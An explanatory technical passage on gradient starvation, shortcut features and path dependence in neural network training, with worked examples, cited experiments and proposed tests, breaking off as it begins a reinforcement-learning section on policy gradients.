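Suppose a network sorts examples into two classes, with labels $y$ of 1 and −1, and the sign of its output $f$ is its answer. The margin $m = yf$ is positive when the answer is right, and it grows as the network becomes more confident. Developers usually train such classifiers with the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy:

$$L = \ln(1+e^{-m}), \qquad g(m) = -\frac{dL}{dm} = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

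$g(m)$ is the example's training signal, the rate at which the loss falls as the margin increases. It is 0.5 when the network favors neither class ($m=0$), 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. The gradient for any weight is this signal multiplied by the weight's effect on the margin. All features in an example therefore share the same signal, and when any one of them raises the margin, the signal shrinks for all of them.

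### Two features that always agree

Take a dataset in which every example contains two features that both match the label, one with amplitude 3 and the other with amplitude 1. The inputs are $x_1 = 3y$ and $x_2 = y$. A linear model computes $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, so its margin is $m = 3w_1 + w_2$. With very small steps, and both weights starting at zero, gradient descent gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 3\,g(m), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = g(m)$$

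Throughout training, the first weight is three times the second. The strong feature contributes $3w_1$ to the margin and the weak one contributes $w_2$, so the strong feature's contribution is always nine times as large. The factor of three enters twice because a feature's amplitude affects both how fast its weight grows and how much each unit of weight adds to the output.

Part of that gap would exist without competition, since a weak feature is slower to learn even on its own. Training the same model on the weak feature alone isolates the effect of starvation. The margin then follows $dm/dt = g(m)$, which gives $t = m + e^m - 1$. With both features, the margin grows ten times as fast at any value of $m$, so $t = (m+e^m-1)/10$. When the strong feature contributes 5, the weak one contributes 0.56, the total margin is 5.56 and $t$ is about 26. Trained alone for the same time, the weak feature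 would have contributed about 3.2, so the strong feature has cut its contribution by a factor of almost six.

In a two-layer model the effect is much larger. Let each feature's weight be a product of two equal factors, as in the model that Saxe and colleagues solved, and let both products start at 0.001. Then

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 6\,w_1\,g(m), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 2\,w_2\,g(m)$$

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, and the strong one grows at three times the rate. Dividing one equation by the other removes the shared signal and leaves

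$$\frac{w_2}{0.001} = \left(\frac{w_1}{0.001}\right)^{1/3}$$

The strong feature contributes 5 when $w_1 = 5/3$, which is 1,667 times its starting value. The cube root of 1,667 is 11.9, so $w_2$ has reached only 0.0119. The strong feature's contribution is therefore $5/0.0119$, or about 420, times the weak feature's. This takes about 8.8 units of time. On its own, the weak feature would have reached a contribution of about 1.7 in that time.

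The signal $g$ cancels in both versions, so the ratio depends on how far the strong feature has been learned, not on the choice of loss. With a squared error and a target of 1, the linear model would stop at contributions of 0.9 and 0.1, again a ratio of 9 to 1. Two features that give every example the same label correspond to a single pattern of error, so any error that one removes is no longer there for the other to reduce. This is consistent with the kernel calculation, in which a pattern with a large eigenvalue doesn't hold back one with a small eigenvalue, because that result concerns separate patterns of error.

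As long as the strong feature is always right, the suppression is permanent for practical purposes, even though the signal never reaches zero with the logistic loss. In the two-layer model, raising the strong feature's contribution from 5 to 10 takes about 46 times as long as all the training before it, and the weak feature's weight grows by a quarter in that time. For the weak feature to contribute 1, the strong one would have to contribute three million.

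### What counterexamples change

Now suppose that the strong feature points to the wrong label in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, while the weak feature is still always right. Once the strong feature contributes $s$ to the output and the weak one almost nothing, ordinary examples have a margin of $s$ and exceptions have a margin of $-s$. The ordinary examples push the strong feature's weight up and the exceptions push it down. The two balance when

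$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g(s) = \varepsilon\,g(-s), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With exceptions in 5% of cases, the strong feature levels off at a contribution of 2.9. Both kinds of example push the weak feature's weight up, because it is right on both, and the signal it receives is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g(s) + \varepsilon\,g(-s) = 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$$

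For 5% this is 0.095, about a fifth of the signal at the start of training. It stays near that level until the weak feature has grown enough to correct the exceptions. In the two-layer model the weak feature then grows exponentially at a rate of $2 \times 0.095 = 0.19$, so it takes about $\ln(100)/0.19 = 24$ units of time to go from a contribution of 0.01 to 1. This is a little under three times as long as the strong feature took to reach 5 when it was always right.

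| Share of exceptions | Strong feature levels off at | Signal left for the weak feature | Time for the weak feature to go from 0.01 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 13 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.095 | 24 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.020 | 116 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.002 | 1,150 |
| None | No limit | Falls towards zero | Longer than any training run |

If an early shortcut fails in a few cases, it delays the later feature instead of suppressing it permanently, and the delay is roughly inversely proportional to how common those exceptions are. A shortcut that fails in one case in twenty may no longer affect the network's answers by the end of training, while one that fails in one case in a thousand could easily still affect them.

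The calculation leaves out memorisation. A large network can also fit the exceptions one by one, after which they no longer provide a signal for learning anything else. This probably happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the ambiguous number.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, found a related failure in a task with no shortcut. Their networks had one hidden layer and 3,124 inputs, many of them unrelated to the label, and the hardest group of test examples required combining several relevant inputs. All 20 optimiser settings they tried stayed near 50% on that group, which is chance. When they trained the networks again with the first-layer weights from the irrelevant inputs frozen at their random starting values, accuracy rose to between 68% and 71%, depending on the optimiser. Hiding the irrelevant inputs after ordinary training didn't help, so the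 damage had happened during training. One explanation is that the networks used the irrelevant inputs to memorise examples, which removed the signal for the real rule, though Zhang and Liu don't establish the internal mechanism. In another task, which did contain shortcuts, the hardest group stayed near chance even with every input unrelated to the rule removed.

### Definition and evidence

In most data, features differ in strength from example to example. Pezeshki and colleagues handle this by using a singular value decomposition to split a network's behaviour on the training set into features, each with a strength $s_i$. They write $z_j^*$ for how strongly the trained network responds to feature $j$. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if

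$$\frac{dz_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In other words, making one feature stronger would make the trained network respond less to the other. They prove this for two features of unequal strength that affect slightly overlapping sets of examples. The proof uses the kernel approximation, the logistic loss and weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

This theorem compares the end points of different training runs. As *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out, it doesn't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training. *Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) reports a more direct measurement from a network that combined images with another kind of data. The gradient reaching the image part rose at first, then faded early as the dominant kind of data reduced the shared loss. Adding a separate loss kept the image part learning.

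Pezeshki and colleagues also show the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a vertical line just fitted between the groups. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate and drew its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, switching to Adam, or using several standard methods against overfitting didn't change this.

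The earlier paper, by Tachet des Combes and colleagues, focused on how often features occur. They consider a class in which every example has one feature and a tenth of the examples also have another. Neither feature appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that when a network's confidence on examples with only the common feature reaches 99.99%, its confidence on an example with only the rare one is at most 72%. Some of this gap comes from rarity itself, since the network can learn about the rare feature only from the tenth of the examples that have it.

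In one experiment, researchers brightened photographs of dogs, darkened photographs of cats, and trained a network on the results. The network was 100% accurate on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% accurate on unaltered ones. The researchers concluded that the brightness feature starved all the others because it was more frequent. But the change in brightness was also very large, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a feature's frequency from that of its strength.

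*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses "gradient starvation" for a different effect in language models. It argues that syntax dominates each update because the loss curves more steeply in the directions that encode syntax than in those that encode meaning. In the approximation it uses, each direction progresses independently, so for the same step size, meaning would be learned just as slowly if there were no syntax to learn. Like the argument for spectral bias, this one concerns learning order, and it gives no reason to think that learning syntax slows the learning of meaning.

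### A proof for XOR

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a suppression result for a nonlinear network that learns its own features, a case that neither the two-feature example nor the kernel theorem covers. The inputs are $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The label follows the exclusive-or (XOR) rule: it is 1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match. Neither input alone gives any information about the label, so the network must find both at once to learn this core feature. The third input is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share $\lambda$ of cases, and the remaining inputs are random.

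The theorem applies to a two-layer network whose layers are trained together, using SGD with the logistic loss and a fresh batch of examples at every step. It describes the network's accuracy at the point in training by which it would have learned XOR if the shortcut had been absent. As $d$ grows, this accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it fails.

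In a very short first stage of training, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The core feature grows at a similar proportional rate, but its initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it falls far behind, although it is not yet suppressed. Suppression begins once the shortcut has produced large margins on the ordinary examples. The training signal from those examples then shrinks exponentially, and the core feature almost stops growing for the rest of the period the proof covers, which is most of training.

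The proof requires small starting weights, large batches and, most importantly, exceptions that become rarer as $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ shrinking faster than $1/\log d$. Under this condition the shortcut keeps growing throughout, whereas with a constant $\lambda$ it reaches a plateau, as in the table above. For a simplified network with a single unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the same plateau, $\ln((1-\lambda)/\lambda)$, and the same remaining signal, $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$. The core feature's growth rate is the product of the plateau and the remaining signal, because both features share the unit's output weight, which the shortcut has already enlarged. When exceptions are rare, the larger plateau therefore offsets part of the lost signal. They do not fully prove that a complete network recovers.

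Their simulations support both parts of the account. In a network with 100 inputs and 10 hidden units, the shortcut failed in 10% of cases but still suppressed the core feature for the whole run. When exceptions were more frequent, several units began to learn XOR at around step 500, and larger networks eventually classified both ordinary examples and exceptions correctly. The shortcut shrank but didn't disappear, and some units used it while others used XOR.

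The theory covers two-layer networks with binary inputs and a single shortcut. Because every batch is new, the network also can't memorise exceptions, so networks that see the same data many times could recover more slowly than in the simulations.

### When suppression is weak

In the two-feature example, the suppression is weaker when the features are closer in strength or the starting weights are larger. If the amplitudes are 1.2 and 1 instead of 3 and 1, the weak feature in the two-layer model contributes about 1 by the time the strong one contributes 5. If the products start at 0.1 instead of 0.001, the ratio is about 20 to 1 instead of 420 to 1. Extreme suppression therefore requires both a clear gap in strength and small starting weights, with which features grow one after another.

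The optimiser matters too. A simplified Adam that moves every weight equally far, however small the gradient, would give both features the same weight and leave their contributions at 3 to 1. Real optimisers don't ignore the gradient's size entirely, and Adam made no difference to the crescents. Learning both features isn't always an improvement. In the digit experiment of Dragutinović and colleagues, it led the Muon network to rely on the added pixel. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggest that starvation helps explain why networks generalise, since it leads them to ignore the peculiarities of individual examples.

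### Remedies

Pezeshki and colleagues propose a method called spectral decoupling, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs:

$$L = \sum_i \ln(1+e^{-m_i}) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i f_i^2$$

Here $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. The loss is now lowest at the same margin for every example. If a strong feature varies in amplitude, a network that relies on it alone will overshoot that margin on some examples and fall short on others, and using other features can reduce these differences. In the kernel approximation, the penalty provably removes the coupling between features.

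| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, with the colours mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in photographs of faces, all groups | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| Hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Small photographs in ten classes, unaltered | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| The same photographs, altered to cause mistakes | 30.1% | 67.7% |

*Accuracy as measured by Pezeshki and colleagues.*

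In the hair-colour task, blond men made up only 0.85% of the training photographs, and ordinary networks often misclassified them. A quarter of the coloured digits had wrong labels, and a network trained without colour reached 73.0% accuracy, so 68.4% is close to the best expected. The network trained with the penalty had still learned the colour shortcut. When shown coloured images with the digit removed, it followed the colour as consistently as the ordinary network, but with less confidence, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present.

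These gains are large, but they relied on knowing about the shortcut. For the coloured digits, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test conditions, as they acknowledge, and the hair-colour version had four settings to tune. Developers who don't know about a shortcut couldn't choose the settings this way.

A higher learning rate may also help, by making the exceptions count for more. In another experiment on coloured digits, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) found that single large updates, presumably caused by exceptions the network had got wrong, repeatedly reset individual units' growing reliance on colour. Another option is to discard some of the ordinary examples, which raises the share of exceptions. Some methods find the exceptions by looking at a first network's early mistakes. LaBonte and Muthukumar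 note that the opening stages in their proof set a minimum training time for that network.

None of these methods would help the weak feature in the original two-feature example, which has no exceptions. Spectral decoupling changes the signal from $g(m)$ to $g(m)-\kappa m$, but both features still receive the same signal, so their contributions in the linear model stay at 9 to 1.

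## Whether learning order decides the final model

Gradient starvation is one way an early-learned feature can determine what the final network relies on, but that doesn't mean learning order usually has this effect. A network may learn a feature first and still rely on it at the end of training, even if learning its features in the opposite order would have produced the same final network.

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, break path dependence (the influence of the course of training on the final model) down into several properties, four of which are fairly easy to turn into experiments:

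1. Variation between runs. If researchers repeat the training with different random seeds, how much do the final models differ? (A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples.)
2. Sensitivity to early interventions. Does a small early change, such as a few special training examples, alter the final model?
3. Survival of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out a particular computation. Do the circuits that form early stay in use, or do later ones replace them?
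4. Predictive power of a mid-training check. If the half-trained network relies on a certain feature, will the finished one rely on it too?

Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that these properties go together, but they offer no proof and remain mostly agnostic about how path-dependent training is. The properties can occur separately. If every run learns colour first and never stops using it, the runs don't vary at all, but the early circuits survive and an early check predicts the outcome perfectly. If a chance event late in training decides which feature a network uses, the runs vary a lot and an early check is useless. A commenter on the post suggests that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others are not, in which case developers could choose between them.

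### A common cause

If a network learns colour before shape and still relies on colour when training ends, learning colour first may have left too little training signal for shape. Alternatively, colour may have been the stronger feature, which made it quick to learn and also gave it more weight in the final solution. In the cluster calculation of Lim and colleagues, the size of a cluster affected both how quickly the network learned it and how much weight it had in the final solution. A network that reached the best linear solution directly would have had the same bias. The compression account also predicts which feature a trained network will use without reference to learning order.

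To tell these explanations apart, an experiment has to change which feature the network learns first while keeping the features and the full set of examples the same. The cleanest method is to present the same examples in a different order. Switching to an optimiser such as Muon doesn't isolate the effect of learning order, because it also changes the updates in other ways.

A strong learning order can leave no trace at all. Take examples with labels $y$ of 1 and −1 and two features. The core feature is $x_2 = y$. The shortcut feature $x_1$ is larger, but it equals $3y$ in only 90% of cases and $-3y$ in the other 10%. A linear model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ starts with both weights at zero and minimises the squared error. Averaged over the examples, gradient descent with very small steps gives

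$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 2.4\,(1-w_2) - 9\,w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = (1-w_2) - 2.4\,w_1$$

At $t = 0.36$ the shortcut contributes 0.66 to the output on an ordinary example and the core feature only 0.17, so the model gets every exception wrong. The core feature overtakes the shortcut at about $t = 1.6$. By $t = 10$ the shortcut contributes 0.03 and the core feature 0.97, and these values converge to 0 and 1. The loss has only one minimum, at the only pair of weights that fits every example, so the model would end up there from any starting weights.

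Order can matter when several solutions fit part of the training data. Suppose half of the examples contain both features, which now always agree, and the other half contain only the core feature ($x_1 = 0$). A model that trains on the core-only half first reaches $w_2 = 1$. It then makes no errors on the other half, so $w_1$ stays at 0. A model that trains on the halves in the opposite order first reaches $w_1 = 0.3$ and $w_2 = 0.1$. The core-only half then raises $w_2$ to 1 but can't change $w_1$, because the shortcut is absent there. If the shortcut later points to the wrong label, the first model gives an output of 1 in favour of the right label, while the second gives only 0.1.

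Both models saw the same examples, so the order must have caused the difference. But the difference would disappear if both then trained on all the examples mixed together, because only $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 1$ fit both halves. An order-reversal test should therefore end by training both models on the same shuffled mixture. It should also account for step size, because developers usually shrink the steps as training goes on, which gives early examples more influence regardless of what the network learned from them.

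Networks with several layers usually have many minima, so shuffled training at the end may or may not erase an early difference.

### Copies of BERT that agree and then diverge

Some of the best evidence of variation between runs comes from BERT, an early language model from Google. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies had the same pretrained weights and training examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into an answer.

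All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples of the same kind, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs that share their words but not their meaning. For instance, a doctor visiting a lawyer doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on swaps like this one ranged from 0% to 66%, averaging 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so most copies relied heavily on the shortcut of assuming that a sentence follows from any other sentence containing the same words.

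The seed affected how the copies handled some constructions, but on others every copy made the same mistake. When the first sentence was in the passive voice, as in "the senators were helped by the managers", all 100 copies scored between 0% and 4% on questions such as whether the senators helped the managers.

McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the loss has many equally attractive minima, so small chance differences in training determine which one the network reaches. Their experiment can't show which differences matter, because the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer varied together. Shuffling the examples at random also doesn't show whether the copies that learned word overlap sooner relied on it more.

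Ordinary test scores can exaggerate the variation between runs as well as hide it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases.

For the smaller size, test-set accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. Most of that came from which examples happened to be in the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* puts the deviation over all examples of that kind at 0.21 points. For the larger size, the deviation over all such examples was 2.08 points, so those runs did differ in ordinary accuracy.

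Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked at where such copies end up in the space of possible weights. For two copies with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they computed the loss of the blends in between:

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If the loss doesn't rise along this line, the two copies lie in the same basin; if it rises in the middle, a barrier separates their basins. Juneja and colleagues grouped the copies by the height of these barriers, measured only on ordinary examples. The groups matched how the copies behaved on the misleading examples. In the sentence task, which used models trained by McCoy and colleagues, copies in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Copies in the larger group were sensitive to grammatical structure but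 used it for different shortcuts.

Juneja and colleagues also followed the copies during fine-tuning on a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing. Copies near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the group that generalised better. Copies near the centre of either group moved further in, so more training of the same kind would probably not have changed their behaviour. This is direct evidence that a mid-training check can predict the final behaviour, at least for copies already well inside a basin, but it doesn't explain why a copy entered one basin and not the other. They also point out that image classifiers seem to reach the same basin in nearly every run, after accounting for units that have the same function in different positions.

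### Critical periods

Covering one of a kitten's eyes for a few weeks after birth can permanently impair that eye's vision, while the same treatment later in life does little harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They first trained a network on small photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarging them again. Then they trained it on sharp photographs for another 160 epochs (passes through the data), as many as an unimpaired network received. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and it made up to three times as many errors as the unimpaired one.

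A second version of the experiment kept the blur 40 epochs long and changed only when it began. The damage was greatest when the blur began at around epoch 30, while the network was still improving rapidly, and a late blur had little or no effect. Because the amount of blurred training stayed the same, this comes close to testing the effect of order alone. A critical period also appeared when Achille and colleagues kept the step size constant, so changes in step size don't explain it.

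The type of early training mattered as much as its timing:

| Early training data | Lasting effect |
|---|---|
| Blurred photographs | Severe |
| Random noise in place of photographs | Milder |
| Photographs turned upside down | Almost none |
| Photographs with the labels permuted | Almost none |

Noise did less harm than blur, even though blurred photographs contain some information. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred photographs learns that images have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Upside-down photographs still contain edges and textures, so the features a network learns from them remain useful.

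One measure of what changed inside the networks is how strongly the output depends on the weights in each layer. In an unimpaired network, the middle layers mattered most. After training on blurred images, the top layer did. If the blur was removed early, the middle layers regained their importance, but if it was removed later, the balance between layers hardly changed. This is evidence that early circuits survive, though only at the level of whole layers.

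Critical periods don't depend on one set-up. Achille and colleagues found them with Adam, with several architectures and with handwritten digits, and they were more pronounced in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reports them in networks without nonlinear activation functions.

These experiments show that early data can permanently affect how well a network performs. They don't show whether early learning also determines which of two features a network uses when both work equally well in training, because a network with a critical-period deficit is worse at its task.

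### Early reliance on texture

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied shortcuts more directly in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. They laid faint textures over photographs from ten classes, one texture per class, and varied how often the texture matched the object during early training. A 10% match rate is chance for ten classes, so the texture gives no information about the label, while at 100% it always identifies the label. All the networks then trained on photographs in which the texture was a highly reliable guide to the label.

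To measure reliance on the shortcut, they used photographs in which the texture belonged to the wrong class. The table gives the share that the networks labelled by the object:

| Early match rate | Before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch of it | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 24.3% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
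| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Averages over two architectures and three seeds, as measured by Park and colleagues.*

Early training with an unreliable texture clearly helped, but one epoch of shortcut-rich training removed most of the benefit, and none remained by the end. Park and colleagues conclude that developers need to keep a shortcut unreliable throughout training, because doing so only early on doesn't give lasting protection.

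More of the benefit survived in a simpler task with textured digits. After one epoch of shortcut-rich training, a small network that had started with a match rate of 25% still labelled 63.3% of the conflicting images by shape, compared with 12.5% for one that had started at 75%. A small attention-based network that had started at 25% labelled 95.4% by shape. How quickly later training overwrites an early preference therefore depends on the task and the architecture.

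Blurring the images shown early in training without making the texture less reliable didn't help. Networks trained this way classified by texture almost every time, presumably because the texture survived the blur and still predicted the label.

None of this isolates the effect of order, because the networks saw different images early on, not just the same images in a different order. A network that began with a match rate of 10% had seen many photographs in which the texture was wrong, and it would have learned something from them at any stage of training. Shah and colleagues' finding has the same problem. Their networks relied less on a simple feature when they started from a network that already used the complex features, but that starting network had trained on data without the simple feature.

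The blur and texture experiments appear to conflict, since early blur does lasting damage but an early advantage against texture disappears almost at once. One possible explanation is that a network trained on blurred images lacks circuits for fine detail, which later training has to build in a network that already works fairly well without them. A network that switches from objects to textures may only need to change how much its output depends on each. If so, path dependence will be stronger for which features a network can compute than for which it uses, but nobody has tested this in a single experiment that measures both.

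### Training as a random draw

The strongest case against the importance of order starts from a procedure that has no order. Draw random weights for a network, check whether it fits the training data, and repeat until one does. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that a single draw produces the function $f$. Among the functions that fit the training set $S$, the procedure returns $f$ with probability

$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\ \text{fits}\ S} P(g)}$$

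For example, suppose only three functions fit the data, and random weights produce them 6, 3 and 1 times in a million draws. The procedure returns them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. This is a form of Bayesian sampling, in which the random weights supply the prior probabilities and the data rule out every function that doesn't fit.

Mingard and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated these probabilities for several standard networks and datasets, and compared them with how often SGD arrived at the same functions. The two correlated well, and SGD mostly found the few functions that were likely under random drawing. They conclude that SGD behaves to first order like a Bayesian sampler and isn't the main source of a network's inductive bias. If so, factors other than learning order would determine the final model.

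Runs can differ widely under the sampling view. With the probabilities above, two runs would end with different functions 54% of the time, even though nothing early in either run had a lasting influence. So the disagreement among the copies of BERT isn't by itself evidence that early learning matters. If reordering the data changed how often runs end with each function, that would be hard to explain under the sampling view.

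Mingard and colleagues also accept that SGD and the sampler differ in second-order ways, and these differences may be what matters here. The agreement between SGD and the sampler explains why trained networks generalise at all, but a small departure from the sampler's probabilities could decide which of two features a network uses when both do well on ordinary test examples.

Other researchers have asked whether networks found without gradient descent perform as well as trained ones. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with opposite results. Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that networks whose weights were drawn at random until they fitted the training data performed about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that experiment, and in their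 own tests the randomly drawn networks did worse, especially the wide ones.

Alexander and colleagues then proved results for a simpler problem, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a limited set of measurements. The table has a simple structure, such as every row being a multiple of the same row. Drawing weights at random works less well as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the measurements, but it improves as more matrices are added, until it is perfect. The result for depth assumes no activation function and weights drawn from a normalised bell curve. In their experiments, gradient descent did well in both cases.

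The result for wide matrices shows that gradient descent can contribute something that random drawing doesn't. The proof doesn't identify the cause, but learning order may be part of it, because linear networks with small starting weights learn strong features first, which could steer them towards simple tables.

The most general result in favour of random drawing is from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They consider a network of width $W$ and depth $D$, with weights drawn uniformly from all those that fit the data, when a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the same data. Its error on new examples is at most about

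$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, if one leaves out constants and logarithms. With $w = 10$, $d = 3$, $W = 1{,}000$ and $D = 30$, the numerator is 900,000, whereas the large network has about 29 million weights. The error is this low because the small network fits inside the large one in an enormous number of ways, which together take up far more of the possible weights than the solutions that generalise badly. A version of the result holds even when some of the training labels are wrong.

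However, Madhow and Wang measure error on new examples of the same kind as the training data, and all 100 copies of BERT did well by that standard. A proof that random drawing generalises in this sense doesn't show whether it would favour colour or shape when both fit the training data, or whether gradient descent would make the same choice.

### How quickly training forgets

A network's starting weights are an obvious place to look for a lasting influence of its past. In the image classifiers of Das and colleagues, the size of the starting weights still affected test accuracy after slow training with plain SGD. When they extended training from 300 epochs to 5,000, the accuracy gap between the best and worst starting sizes stayed at about 26 percentage points. A well-tuned recipe that combined large steps, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images reduced the gap to zero and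 produced the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

A model with two weights shows why. Suppose the output is $ab$ times the input and the target value of $ab$ is 4. With very small steps,

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(4-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(4-ab)$$

Multiplying the equations by $2a$ and $2b$ shows that $a^2$ and $b^2$ always change at the same rate, so the difference $a^2-b^2$ never changes. If that difference starts at 0, training ends at $a = b = 2$. If it starts at 15, training ends at $a = 4$ and $b = 1$. The final weights therefore depend on the initial weights, even though the model computes the same function in both cases.

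Weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks both weights at every step, so the difference between them fades in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$. About 15% of it remains at $\lambda t = 0.94$, and less than 0.01% at $\lambda t = 4.7$. Das and colleagues found a similar threshold in a full image classifier trained with SGD. The gap in test accuracy was 17.4 points at an accumulated weight decay of 0.94, but below 1 point at 4.7. In their account, the number of epochs matters only because this effect accumulates over training. Noise from small batches adds to it in proportion to the square of the step size divided by the batch size, which explains why slow training on large batches forgets so little.

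Das and colleagues' results also count against the simplest version of the sampling view. Networks that kept the influence of their random starting weights generalised unevenly, while those that lost it generalised well. The researchers infer that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from pressures that accumulate during training rather than from the random starting weights.

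Even when training erases the effect of the starting weights' size, it may not erase the effect of which feature was learned first. Adam largely removed the influence of starting size, yet networks trained with Adam still had critical periods. The effect of starting size is also unusually easy to erase because weight decay acts directly on the size of the weights, while nothing comparable pushes a network away from a shortcut that always gives the right answer.

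In grokking, a network first fits its training examples and learns to generalise only after much more training, which shows that a different solution can replace an early one late in training. *Same features, different encodings* compares grokking with steady learning on three simple tasks and reports that both led to the same features, although one encoding could be up to ten times as efficient as the other.

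### Tests that would separate the explanations

Few of these experiments were designed to separate learning order from its causes. Researchers have looked for order effects more directly in agents that learn one goal after another, but for most networks the evidence comes from experiments that vary the seed, the data or the starting weights.

Researchers could make better use of seeds by varying the starting weights and the order of the examples separately. With ten of each, they could train all 100 combinations. If runs with the same example order behaved alike whatever their starting weights, the order would be the cause. Researchers could also save a checkpoint partway through training and continue training several copies of it with differently shuffled data. Suppose half of all runs end up relying on colour and half on shape. If ten copies of one checkpoint all end up relying on colour,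 and ten copies of another all rely on shape, then something before the checkpoint determined the outcome. Repeating this with earlier checkpoints would show when the outcome was determined.

Each test also has a result that is easy to misread:

| Test | If the final models differ | If the final models are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered data: train on the same examples in opposite orders, then on the same shuffled mixture | Early learning itself affected the result, and a common cause such as feature strength can't explain the difference | Order left no lasting trace, provided that the reordering did change which feature the networks learned first |
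| Many seeds: vary the starting weights and the example order separately | Training can reach several solutions, though a random draw could produce the same spread without any influence from early learning | Either the route doesn't matter, or every run takes the same route |
| Branching from checkpoints: continue copies of one half-trained network with differently shuffled data | Events after the checkpoint still decide the outcome | The checkpoint had already settled the outcome, but only if copies of other checkpoints end differently |
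| Longer training: compare a network with the same network much later | The early solution was temporary, and a check at the earlier point would have been misleading | The solution is stable on this data, perhaps only because no example counts against it |

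## Reinforcement learning among equally rewarded strategies

An image classifier is given the right label for every training image, even if it would almost never have predicted that label, but a model trained by reinforcement learning gets feedback only on what it tries. A strategy it rarely tries is rarely reinforced, even if it works, so the strategies it already uses have an advantage that doesn't come from their reward. Path dependence therefore has a more direct cause here than in supervised learning, and in simple cases one can calculate its size.

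### How a leading strategy pulls ahead

Suppose the coding assistant is being trained to write code that removes duplicates from a customer list. The code can do this correctly by sorting the list and comparing neighbouring entries, or by keeping a lookup table of the customers already processed. Early in training, 30% of the assistant's attempts use sorting, 10% use a lookup table and the other 60% don't work.

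A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. In a softmax policy, each action $i$ has a score $z_i$, and its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The average reward is $\bar{R} = \sum_j p_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the reward for action $j$. Raising $z_i$ slightly increases $p_i$ at the rate $p_i(1-p_i)$ and decreases every other $p_j$ at the rate $p_ip_j$. Adding up the effects on the average reward gives the policy gradient:

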